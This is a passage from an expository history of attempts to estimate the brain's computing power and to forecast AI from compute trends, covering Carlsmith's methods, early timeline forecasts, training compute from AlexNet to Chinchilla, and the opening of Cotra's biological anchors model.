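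Participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation mostly thought that the necessary level of detail lay between spiking neurons and metabolism. The estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million, or 23 doublings. People who attend such a workshop are also not a random sample of neuroscientists. The figures are rough too. Carlsmith points out that the inputs Sandberg and Bostrom use elsewhere would give 10^19 for spiking neurons instead of 10^18.

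Simulation projects have produced similar numbers. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate 10,000 detailed neurons on a computer that performs 2.28 × 10^13 operations per second. He estimated that simulating the whole brain in the same detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second. His own count of 10^11 neurons, however, gives 2 × 10^20. The lower figure fits the cortex alone, which has 10 to 20 billion neurons. Henry Markram, who led Blue Brain, estimated in 2018 that a molecular simulation of the brain in real time would take about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s.

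Nobody has shown which level is enough, even for a small animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote in 2020, no simulated worm behaved like the real one in a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked measurements of what the neurons do, and they could not have worked out which details to keep just by using faster computers. Computing power therefore does not seem to have been the main obstacle.

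### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods and relied mostly on the one he calls the mechanistic method.

This method models the brain's parts, but only in the detail that affects performance. A process inside a cell can affect the rest of the brain only through the signals the cell sends out, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's biology. Carlsmith adds up the compute needed for signals at synapses, for working out when each neuron fires, for learning and for other kinds of signalling. For synapses, one FLOP per spike gives a range of 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, and he raises the top to 10^17 by allowing up to 100 FLOP per spike.

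The four orders of magnitude of uncertainty come from the number of synapses and the firing rate, which contribute a factor of ten each, and the computation per spike, which contributes a factor of 100. Carlsmith chose 100 FLOP per spike to cover the one estimate of 40 and leave some room for things he might have missed.

He gives firing decisions the same range of 10^13 to 10^17, for different reasons. He also thinks that learning probably needs no more than 1 to 100 FLOP per spike. One reason is that the standard way of training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them. Another is that many of the brain's lasting changes happen slowly. He is unsure about this, because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns.

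The functional method starts with the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. The method can also give high figures as well as low ones, since some deep neural networks that imitate cells in the retina need far more compute than Moravec's edge detectors.

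The limit method is based on a principle that the physicist Rolf Landauer stated in 1961. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) gives it as a minimum energy of kT ln 2 for erasing one bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. (Sandberg's published limit of 1.6 × 10^22 is higher because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit.)

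This limit is about three million times Merkle's, although both start from the brain's energy use. Merkle used the energy that a nerve signal actually uses, while Landauer's principle gives the minimum that physics allows. One study that Carlsmith cites found that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the physical minimum, a range that includes the difference between the two limits. Carlsmith does not consider the limit airtight. Applying it to computers requires assuming that a machine needs no more than about one FLOP for each bit the brain erases.

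The communication method starts from how fast the brain moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated this speed in "traversed edges per second", a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links in a network. It then assumed that the brain has the same ratio of communication to arithmetic as some existing computers, and got 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check these estimates. The assumption has the same weakness as Moravec's memory check, because engineers choose the ratio in computers.

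Carlsmith estimates 10^15 FLOP/s, but he gives up to a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The table below shows what he and the others estimated.

| Estimate | Operations per second | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, from energy | at most 2 × 10^15 | signals the brain can afford to send |
| Merkle, from the retina | 10^12 to 10^14 | doing the job |
| Bostrom, upper | 10^17 | simulating each neuron |
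| Bostrom, lower | 10^14 | doing the job |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 | simulating each connection |
| Kurzweil, 2005, from brain regions | 10^14 to 10^15 | doing the job |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper | 10^19 | simulating one person's personality |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10^15 to 10^43 | simulation at different levels of detail |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | doing the job, with a simplified model of the brain |

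### How much a single neuron computes

Neuroscientists mainly disagree about how complicated a neuron's behaviour is. Carlsmith found that experts often started from opposite assumptions. Some began with a simple model that had worked in a few cases and asked for evidence that it left out something important, while others began with the full biology and asked for evidence that any of it could safely be ignored. Because so little was known about what most circuits do, neither group could easily persuade the other.

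The choice of model makes an enormous difference. These are Carlsmith's figures for computing when 10^11 neurons fire:

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| The simple unit used in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, with equations for the electric currents | 10^17 |
| Deep network that imitates a detailed model | 10^21 |
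| The detailed model itself | about 10^24, very roughly |

The best-known evidence for a high figure is a deep network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. The network needed seven layers, and by Carlsmith's calculation it uses 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for a single cell. It needed so many layers because of one type of receptor, called NMDA, which makes the combined effect of several inputs more complicated. When the team removed the receptor's effects from the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

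There are several reasons to be careful with this result. The network imitated a computer model of a neuron, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living one. The team also said a smaller network might imitate the model equally well. More fundamentally, a system can be hard to predict without doing any useful computing. Carlsmith's example is a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but cannot do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a good test, teaching a real neuron a task that their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it.

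Other evidence for complexity comes from dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can produce spikes of their own, though many simple models treat them as wires. One set of recordings in living animals found five to ten times as many spikes in the dendrites as in the cell body. Spikes use a lot of energy, so it would be surprising if these did nothing.

Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic, argued that dendrites still add little compute because they branch like a tree. If a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a more complicated operation that takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among ten branches, each with its own complicated operation, raises the total only to 1,120 FLOP. A tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, so branching can multiply the total by at most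 about 11. The argument is much weaker if the computer has to update every branch each millisecond whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith found that a few hundred branches per neuron could then raise his estimate a hundredfold or more.

The estimates also depend on how precisely a simulation must time spikes. Barn owls locate sounds by timing differences of a millisecond or less, so at least some circuits depend on exactly when spikes arrive. A simulation that updates all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond performs 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, compared with 10^13 to 10^15 if it computes only when a spike arrives. Bostrom considered a version of this problem in 1998 and calculated that finer timing would multiply his upper estimate by ten and delay the hardware by three to five years.

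But the brain is too noisy for precise spike timing to matter everywhere. Some synapses pass on fewer than a tenth of the spikes that reach them. In one large simulated network, changing a single spike completely reorganised the firing within half a second. Real brains tolerate such disturbances all the time, which suggests that many circuits rely on average firing rates. Noise also limits how precise a computer's numbers would need to be. Estimates of how much one synapse stores range from a fraction of a bit to about five bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, compared with the 32 bits used in a standard FLOP.

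Work on small circuits also supports simpler models. About 30 neurons in a crab's stomach produce the rhythms that move its muscles. Researchers simulated 20 million versions of a simplified three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different settings gave nearly the same rhythm, so a computer could produce the rhythm without copying any particular setting. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details help it change smoothly from one rhythm to another, which most models cannot reproduce. A model can therefore produce the rhythm researchers tested but lack an ability the animal needs.

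Chemical signals are probably a weaker reason for a high figure. The brain uses many substances besides the ones that cross synapses, and some clearly affect behaviour, but they tend to spread slowly and act on whole groups of cells. A neuron that releases the hormone oxytocin sends out about one packet every few seconds, and each packet may take several hundred spikes to trigger. Glia, the brain's other cells, can respond to neurons within a few hundred milliseconds, but many of their signals take seconds. Carlsmith concludes that such processes can matter to the brain without adding much to the compute. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording raised a more serious challenge with him. If the brain learns by adjusting its ion channels, the tiny pores that let charge into a cell, then an estimate should count channels instead of synapses, and there are far more of them.

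This evidence somewhat favours the lower figures if the goal is to perform the brain's tasks, and Carlsmith's upper limit of 10^17 already allows for a fairly detailed model of every neuron. The evidence is much less useful for simulating the brain, where Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that arithmetic is no longer the main hardware bottleneck.

### The dates

Bostrom forecast when the world's fastest supercomputer would match a brain. The record at the end of 1997 was 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and he assumed it would double every 12 to 18 months. He gave dates of 2004 to 2008 for his lower estimate of the brain's computing power and 2015 to 2024 for his upper one, though the upper range works out to about 2014 to 2022 from his own numbers. He expected AI laboratories to wait up to ten more years for comparable machines. He also made a separate "wild guess" that by 2012 neuroscientists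 would understand the brain's basic principles well enough to copy them.

The hardware arrived on schedule. IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second by October 2005, and Fugaku was well past 10^17 in 2020. Bostrom was much less sure about when superhuman AI would arrive. He had set out "the case for" its arrival in the first third of the century, but in 2008 he explained that one could also make a case against, and that he thought the chance of it happening by 2033 was less than 50 percent.

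Kurzweil consistently predicted human-level machines for 2029. A Foresight Institute post, whose author also wrote the 2007 book *Beyond AI*, shows how such a date follows from a brain estimate of 10^16 operations per second. A top personal computer of 2007 performed about 10^11, so computers had to become 100,000 times faster. At a fixed price, they were improving about 300-fold every decade, so this would take 20 years. The author preferred a figure near Moravec's, about 3 × 10^13, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it around 2020. Two years later he noticed that graphics processors already offered about 2 × 10^12 for $500, so a hobbyist could reach his figure by combining enough of them. Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders, thought that existing computers were powerful enough, which would make these dates irrelevant.

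| Forecaster | Brain estimate | Machine | Hardware date | Date for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, lower | 10^14 | fastest supercomputer | 2004 to 2008 | under 50 percent for superintelligence by 2033 |
| Bostrom, upper | 10^17 | fastest supercomputer | 2015 to 2024 | under 50 percent for superintelligence by 2033 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | cheap computer | late 2020s, by the Foresight Institute's calculation | 2029 |
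| Legg | none given | fastest supercomputer | 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 | most likely 2025, average 2028 |

The December 2009 forecast by Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, relies on growing computing power but is the only one in the table that does not compare it with a figure for the brain. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 FLOP/s by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. Fugaku fell short of the 2020 figure by a factor of about 2.5. He concluded that "computer power is unlikely to be the issue anymore" and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would still help, because researchers could search faster and use less efficient algorithms.

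Legg was working among neuroscientists in London at the time, and he thought they already understood one important part of the brain fairly well. This was reinforcement learning, in which an animal or a program learns from rewards. The cortex was harder, and he doubted that neuroscience would help much with it for at least five years, so he looked to machine learning instead. He guessed that within ten years, methods such as deep belief networks, an early kind of neural network with many layers, would be powerful enough to "essentially fill the role of cortex" in an intelligent machine. He had recently read that graphics cards could train large deep belief networks about 100 times as fast as ordinary processors.

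For a decade, Legg had predicted that roughly human-level AI would arrive in 2025. When he worked out his probabilities more carefully, 2025 remained the most likely year, but the average was 2028, and he gave a 90 percent chance that such AI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that this range was very narrow given that other well-informed people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and the growth of computing power gave similar dates, but he admitted that his sample might be biased.

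At the end of 2011 Legg left his forecast unchanged and added a nearer one. He expected to see an impressive "proto-AGI", an early form of general AI, within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and would solve simple problems, including some that were new to it. It would have learned nearly all of these abilities rather than been programmed with them.

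## How image recognition and language models arrived, 2009 to 2022

In October 2012, less than a year after Legg had forecast a proto-AGI, a neural network won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that nearly all the contestants soon switched to the same method. A neural network consists of many simple units linked by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. To train one, a computer compares the network's output with the right answer, changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for millions of examples. Over the next ten years, networks trained this way beat the best human Go players and learned to write fluent prose. Whether brain-based forecasts anticipated any of these advances depends partly on how much compute each took and what else it required.

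### Graphics chips and AlexNet

Graphics chips draw video games by doing the same simple arithmetic on many pixels at once, and neural networks need similar arithmetic. Researchers were trying the chips for machine learning by 2005, but programming them was awkward until Nvidia released CUDA, its general-purpose programming system, in 2007. In 2009 a Stanford group trained deep belief networks up to 70 times as fast on a graphics chip as on an ordinary processor. A year later, a Swiss group used a graphics chip to train a network with 12 million weights to read handwritten digits about as well as people do. The training took only about 10^14 FLOP and used a method from the 1980s.

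Photographs are much harder to recognize than digits, and nobody had enough labelled ones to train a large network. According to the database company Pinecone, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li noticed around 2006 that her colleagues focused on improving models and paid little attention to data. She thought larger datasets that reflected the variety of the real world might matter more. Her project, ImageNet, collected over 15 million labelled photographs in about 22,000 categories. An annual contest using 1,000 of those categories began in 2010. The winners in the first two years relied on hand-designed image features, according to KubeDojo's *The ImageNet Smash*, a chapter of an online history.

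In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network, now known as AlexNet, on 1.3 million of these pictures. It had 60 million parameters. Five of its eight layers were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for gamers. It used about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, so the two cards together averaged about 10^12 FLOP/s.

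The contest's usual score is top-5 error, the share of pictures whose correct category is not among the program's five best guesses. AlexNet scored 18.9 percent on the 2010 test pictures. In the 2012 contest, AlexNet's team averaged the guesses of several such networks and got 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Most entrants used deep convolutional networks in 2013, and almost all did in 2014.

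In 2015, networks beat the human score of about 5 percent errors, which the researcher Andrej Karpathy had set by testing himself on the same task. Microsoft's researchers got just under his error rate in February and won that year's contest in December with 3.6 percent, using the ResNet design. ResNet-152 took about 10^19 FLOP to train, 20 times as much as AlexNet. Calling these results "human-level" is generous, because the contest includes telling apart more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people cannot do. Later studies also found that networks of this kind still made simple mistakes and did worse than people on broader tests.

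### Games

In 2013 DeepMind used reinforcement learning to train a small network of AlexNet's type to play Atari video games. The program received only the pixels on the screen and the score. It beat an expert human player on three of the seven games tried. DeepMind reused AlexNet's software for graphics chips. Training took about 4 × 10^15 FLOP, less than a hundredth of AlexNet's total.

Go has too many possible moves for the kind of search Deep Blue used in chess, so DeepMind's AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and searched only the most promising lines. It learned first from about 160,000 recorded games between people and then by playing against itself. AlphaGo beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Training an early version took an estimated 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a thousand times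 as much as AlexNet.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It learned entirely from games against itself, which took about 400 times as much compute as the first AlphaGo.

### Language models

Earlier language networks mostly processed text one word at a time, which left much of a graphics chip idle. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that processes all the words in a passage at once during training and learns which words are relevant to one another. OpenAI used this design for GPT-1 in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. All three learned by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The text already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label it, and the web provides an enormous amount of text.

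A simple rule gives the training compute of a transformer:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which makes six operations in total. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so it took

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

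Training GPT-3 would take roughly 300 years on one V100 chip running at a third of its full speed, or a year on 300 such chips. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, without any further training. It was much weaker at long chains of reasoning and at keeping a long text coherent.

In 2021 OpenAI trained CLIP to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. CLIP then recognised ImageNet's categories as accurately as one of the ResNets of 2015, without training on any of ImageNet's labelled pictures. Training went through the 400 million pictures 32 times, at about 10^11 FLOP per picture each time, which gives about 10^21 FLOP, not counting the work of adjusting the weights. OpenAI trained the largest version on 256 V100s for 12 days, which comes to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at a third of full speed.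 With thousands of times AlexNet's compute, OpenAI could do without the hand-labelled data that AlexNet had depended on.

DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) showed how much a model's performance depends on the way developers use their compute. DeepMind had earlier trained Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule above, Gopher took 5 × 10^23 FLOP and Chinchilla 6 × 10^23, nearly the same. Chinchilla did better on almost every test because Gopher, like other earlier models, was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

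| Year | System | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Swiss digit reader | 10^14 | 1/5,000 |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | 1 |
| 2013 | Atari player | 4 × 10^15 | under 1/100 |
| 2015 | ResNet-152 | 10^19 | 20 |
| 2015 | AlphaGo | 5 × 10^20 | 1,000 |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero | 2 × 10^23 | 400,000 |
| 2018 | GPT-1 | 10^19 to 10^20 | 20 to 200 |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | a few times 10^21 | several thousand |
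| 2020 | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 600,000 |
| 2021 | CLIP | 10^21 to 10^22 | 2,000 to 20,000 |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 6 × 10^23 | 1.2 million |

### The change in the compute trend

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated the training compute of 123 notable systems from 1952 to 2022. When they estimated the same system two ways, the results differed by up to about a factor of two. They counted only the final training run, so the figures leave out failed attempts and trial runs.

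Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 21 months, close to the two-year doubling of Moore's law. After that it doubled about every six months. Compute did not jump suddenly, and the estimated doubling time is nearly the same whether the new period starts in 2010 or 2012.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in training compute. Excluding the very largest models, the fitted trend rises from 4 × 10^14 FLOP in 2010 to 2 × 10^22 in 2022, a 50-million-fold increase. If compute per dollar doubles every two years, it grows only 64-fold in that time. The remaining factor of nearly 800,000 had to come from longer training, more chips, larger budgets and chips better suited to neural networks.

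The first part of this growth cost very little, because researchers had been using so little compute. AlexNet's two graphics cards could have done 4 × 10^14 FLOP in under seven minutes. The team ran them for most of a week and got over a thousand times as much. Anyone who had extrapolated from the training runs of previous decades would have expected networks to reach AlexNet's total around 2030 and GPT-3's in the 2060s.

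Growth in compute after 2015 did require money. Sevilla and colleagues found a separate group of models, beginning with AlphaGo, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others of their time, and attributed them to the larger budgets of big corporations. Moravec had expected such spending to speed up the work only somewhat.

It is less clear that these large models form a separate trend, because the team first picked them out by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that would select them. Compute in this group doubled about every ten months, but with only 16 models, the plausible range is 8 to 17 months. The team thought the apparent slowdown might be noise. Epoch AI's later growth figures for frontier models correspond to a doubling every five or six months.

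Two earlier studies show how easily a few systems can distort such a trend. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found, from 15 systems, that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov found a doubling time of over two years between 2018 and 2020, and noted that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. Both results depend heavily on AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than other systems of its time. Extending the 2018 trend from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 would have predicted about 550-fold growth, overestimating GPT-3's compute by a factor of more than 300.

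### Did compute set the pace?

The main argument that a lack of computing power had held neural networks back is that the central ideas were old. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who worked on neural networks in the 1980s, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter* (2015) that the learning algorithms existed then, but computers could simulate only a few hundred model neurons, with a single layer between input and output. AlexNet had at least half a million neurons in eight layers. Dettmers (2015), a machine-learning researcher, likewise wrote that sound ideas from the 1990s became feasible only with graphics chips, after which progress was rapid. According to the 2012 AlexNet paper, compute was still the limit, because the network's size depended mainly on the memory of the graphics cards and on how long the researchers were willing to wait.

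At the 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second that Bostrom cites, the fastest computer in the world in 1997 could have trained AlexNet in about four days at full speed, or perhaps two weeks in practice. No one did this, partly because AI researchers did not have such machines, as Moravec had complained. They also lacked ImageNet. By 2012, two researchers and their professor could train AlexNet on hardware that cost about as much as a good personal computer. This fits Moravec's view that progress depends on the computers ordinary researchers own, but not a simple rule that an ability appears once any machine is fast enough.

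The effects of cheap compute and labelled data also cannot be separated by date, because they arrived so close together. CUDA appeared in 2007, ImageNet in 2009 and the contest in 2010. Better training methods helped too. AlexNet used simpler units that learn faster, and dropout, which switches off units at random during training to keep the network from merely memorising its examples. Depth also mattered, since removing any one convolutional layer made the results worse, even though each held no more than 1 percent of the parameters.

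The Atari player is a clearer case of something other than compute holding back progress. It used so little compute that the necessary hardware must have been available for years. DeepMind contributed a way to make reinforcement learning work with a deep network.

The case that progress depended on compute is stronger for language models. A supercomputer could not have trained GPT-3 much earlier. Blue Gene/L, which reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second in 2005, would have needed nearly 40 years. Between 2018 and 2020, OpenAI kept essentially the same design but used several thousand times as much training compute and much more text. GPT-1 needed extra training for each task, whereas GPT-3 could learn many tasks from a few examples.

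Even so, AlphaGo Zero had used about two thirds of GPT-3's compute three years earlier. DeepMind could use that much on Go because self-play supplies unlimited data and there was a clear measure of success. In 2017 the transformer was months old, and nobody had shown that a bigger language model would be worth the expense. OpenAI found good evidence of this in January 2020, when a team led by Jared Kaplan measured how a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as training compute increases. Loss was proportional to compute^-0.05, so ten times as much compute lowered it by about 11 percent. The pattern held over many orders of magnitude, which gave OpenAI a reason to pay for a much larger model.

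The pacing rule therefore describes these years fairly well if it refers to the compute that researchers could get. Until about 2012, their access depended mostly on the price of a graphics card. After 2015, it depended increasingly on how much companies expected to gain. A forecast based on the brain and the price of chips does not include those expectations.

### Cannell's universal learning machine

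In a 2015 essay, Jacob Cannell argued that the way the brain works was a reason to expect computing power to determine how fast AI advanced. He compared two views. In the first, evolution built the brain from many specialised parts, each with its own inherited methods for a task such as recognising faces. Cannell preferred the second, which treats the brain as a universal learning machine. In this view, genes provide a general way of learning, a rough layout, a system of rewards and some simple reflexes, and nearly everything else comes from experience.

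Cannell's most striking evidence was a study from 2000 in which researchers rerouted nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That region developed edge detectors like those in the visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though less well than usual. Some blind people who navigate by listening to echoes use their visual cortex to process the sound. Cannell also argued, much as Moravec had, that the genome is too small to specify many detailed mental programs.

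If he was right, engineers would need a general learning method and enough compute and data to train it, rather than a separate program for each human ability. Deep learning seemed to be such a method, since similar networks had by then succeeded at vision, speech and Atari games.

Readers objected that the same brain regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, and that injuries to the language areas often leave lasting damage. They also pointed out that some young mammals can do complicated things as soon as they are born. Cannell answered that efficient wiring would put each function in the same place in every brain, and that relearning a language after an injury should take about as long as learning it the first time. These replies show only that his view could be correct. Another critic expected progress to come from increasingly specialised networks, with one structure for vision and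 another for language. Later evidence supported Cannell on this point, because the best version of CLIP used transformers for both pictures and text.

Cannell wrote in the essay that artificial general intelligence could arrive around the time people could build and train networks with the brain's computing power, "measured very roughly in terms of neuron/synapse counts", but he named no year. One graphics chip could already handle about 10 billion connections, so he thought the goal "could soon be within the reach of a large organization" and that such AI might appear suddenly. The essay contains no forecast of language models, and its image recognition examples had already happened.

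It was also unclear how many chips he had in mind. One reader divided the brain's 150 trillion synapses by 10 billion and got 15,000 chips, whereas Cannell had earlier suggested 1,000. He explained that chips were efficient only when they ran about 100 copies of a network at once. Suppose each copy has 10 trillion synapses and updates them 100 times a second. Then

100 copies × 10^13 synapses × 100 updates = 10^17 operations per second.

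This would take 100,000 chips running at 10^12 operations per second each, or 1,000 chips per copy. Cannell thought a machine that large was probably far beyond what was practical in 2015, and he guessed that finding the right design would take about $100 billion of research.

In 2022 he summarised the essay as claiming that deep learning would reach general intelligence after matching the brain's "net compute capacity". That summary is fair to the general idea but more precise than the original. In 2015 he measured parity with the brain mainly by the network's size and the compute needed to run it, and he gave no figure for a brain's lifetime compute.

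### What people predicted in advance

The table below lists statements about future AI that their authors based at least partly on compute, in the order they made them.

| Date | Author | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Moravec | 10,000 MIPS would let a robot find objects in a cluttered scene |
| 2011 | Legg | a proto-AGI with basic vision and language within eight years |
| 2011 | Cannell | an artificial cortex was possible "in the near future" |
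| 2012 | Krizhevsky and colleagues | image recognition would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets" |
| 2015 | Dettmers | the brain is so complex that human-level machines are a long way off |
| 2015 | Cannell | general AI around the time networks match the brain's computing power |
| 2020 | Kaplan's team at OpenAI | larger language models would keep getting better at predicting text |

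No known forecast from before 2012 used the computing power of a brain or brain region to predict when general image recognition would arrive, and no known forecast from before 2018 did so for language models like GPT-3. Moravec came closest on vision, but he was writing about robots and gave no date for general image recognition. One could derive a date from his schedule for lizard-like robots, but only by choosing the relevant step in hindsight. Legg came closest on language, with a forecast for the end of 2019. GPT-2 met the language part of that forecast but could not see, hear or move.

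Cannell's 2011 statement comes from a thought experiment about a mind running a million times faster than a person's. He imagined building it from memristors, electronic parts that behave somewhat like synapses, which Hewlett-Packard expected to sell by 2013. He estimated that enough memristors to store a human-sized brain would cost about $200,000. He supposed the mind would spend its time writing books and persuading people, because ordinary computers would seem hopelessly slow to it. After GPT-4 appeared in 2023, Cannell said the story had been right about the early economic value of AI in text generation, though he conceded that memristors had been "overhyped". But the story assumed that researchers would first understand the brain's circuits in detail and copy them, and OpenAI did not build GPT-4 that way.

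The predictions in the AlexNet paper and the Kaplan team's paper proved accurate. Both papers extrapolated from their own new results, and neither compared its networks with a brain. Kaplan's team could predict how well a larger model would guess the next word, but not which new abilities it would have.

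## Cotra's 2020 report: several brain-based estimates combined

Kaplan's team had measured how language models improve as compute grows, but had not estimated how much compute a model would need to do what people do. Later in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, estimated this by combining measurements of neural networks with Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's running compute. Her report was about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

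In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train a transformative model, whereas Moravec had asked when a computer could run as fast as a brain. She also replaced the older method's single brain estimate with six "anchors", biological quantities used to guess the compute required, and gave each one a probability. She circulated the report as a draft and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) that the numbers were "very much in flux".

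### From the brain's speed to a training run

Three of the anchors assume that a transformative model would be an ordinary neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra calculated their training compute with one formula:

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

F is the compute the model uses to run for one "subjective second", meaning the amount of thinking it does in a second at human speed. P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points the model must learn from, and H is the length of each data point in subjective seconds.

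For F, Cotra started from 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raised it to 10^16, because human technology is usually less efficient than nature's. Paul Christiano had compared some man-made things with their natural counterparts and found that the man-made ones tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy.

Cotra next estimated the model's parameter count from its running compute. In most networks, each parameter takes 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. She expected the model to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, judging by how fast people talk, read and react. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, so a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

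Larger networks need more data. From existing systems, Cotra estimated α at about 0.8, and she used 1,700 for K in a worked example. With those values the model needs

1,700 × (3 × 10^14)^0.8 = about 6.5 × 10^14 data points,

or roughly two for every parameter. If each data point lasts 32 seconds, the training run takes

10^16 × 32 × (6.5 × 10^14) = about 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

Cotra's own central figure for this case is 10^31. She used ranges for the inputs and simulated many combinations, so multiplying single values only roughly reproduces her medians.

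In this formula, training compute is proportional to H, because the number of data points depends only on the size of the model and the model has to run for the full length of each one. If each data point lasts nine hours instead of 32 seconds, the same model needs about a thousand times as much compute.

### How long the model must wait for feedback

Cotra called H the effective horizon length, which is roughly the amount of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. H is small for predicting the next word, because each prediction can be checked immediately, and much larger for starting a company, because it may take years to see whether the company succeeds.

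Cotra named horizon length as her biggest source of uncertainty and divided the possible values into three anchors. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium horizon from 17 minutes to about 12 days, and the long horizon from about 12 days to 32 years. Their middle values are 32 seconds, nine hours and about a year.

The argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. Existing training methods are far less efficient. GPT-3 was trained on as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, yet it was much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Cotra doubted that researchers would hand-design a learning method as efficient as a human's. She expected them to train a model to become a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Animals evolved this ability through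 selection over whole generations, so each test of a better learner may take months or years of experience.

There are several ways around this. Engineers can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents reward children for doing homework, or they can break a long task into short pieces of reasoning. Some skills may also carry over from short tasks to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of only about two minutes, yet it beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes. It won mainly through fast, precise fighting and was mediocre at overall strategy.

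Most real tasks mix short and long skills, and the average horizon is very sensitive to the mix. In one of Cotra's examples, the time scales run from one second to a billion seconds, and a fixed share of the remaining data goes to each scale in turn, starting with the shortest. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80 percent and 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long, if it is 20 percent. Nobody knew which share was closer to the truth, so the formula's precision is somewhat misleading.

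### The other three anchors

The lifetime anchor takes the compute a brain performs while growing up and multiplies it by about 1,000, for reasons explained below.

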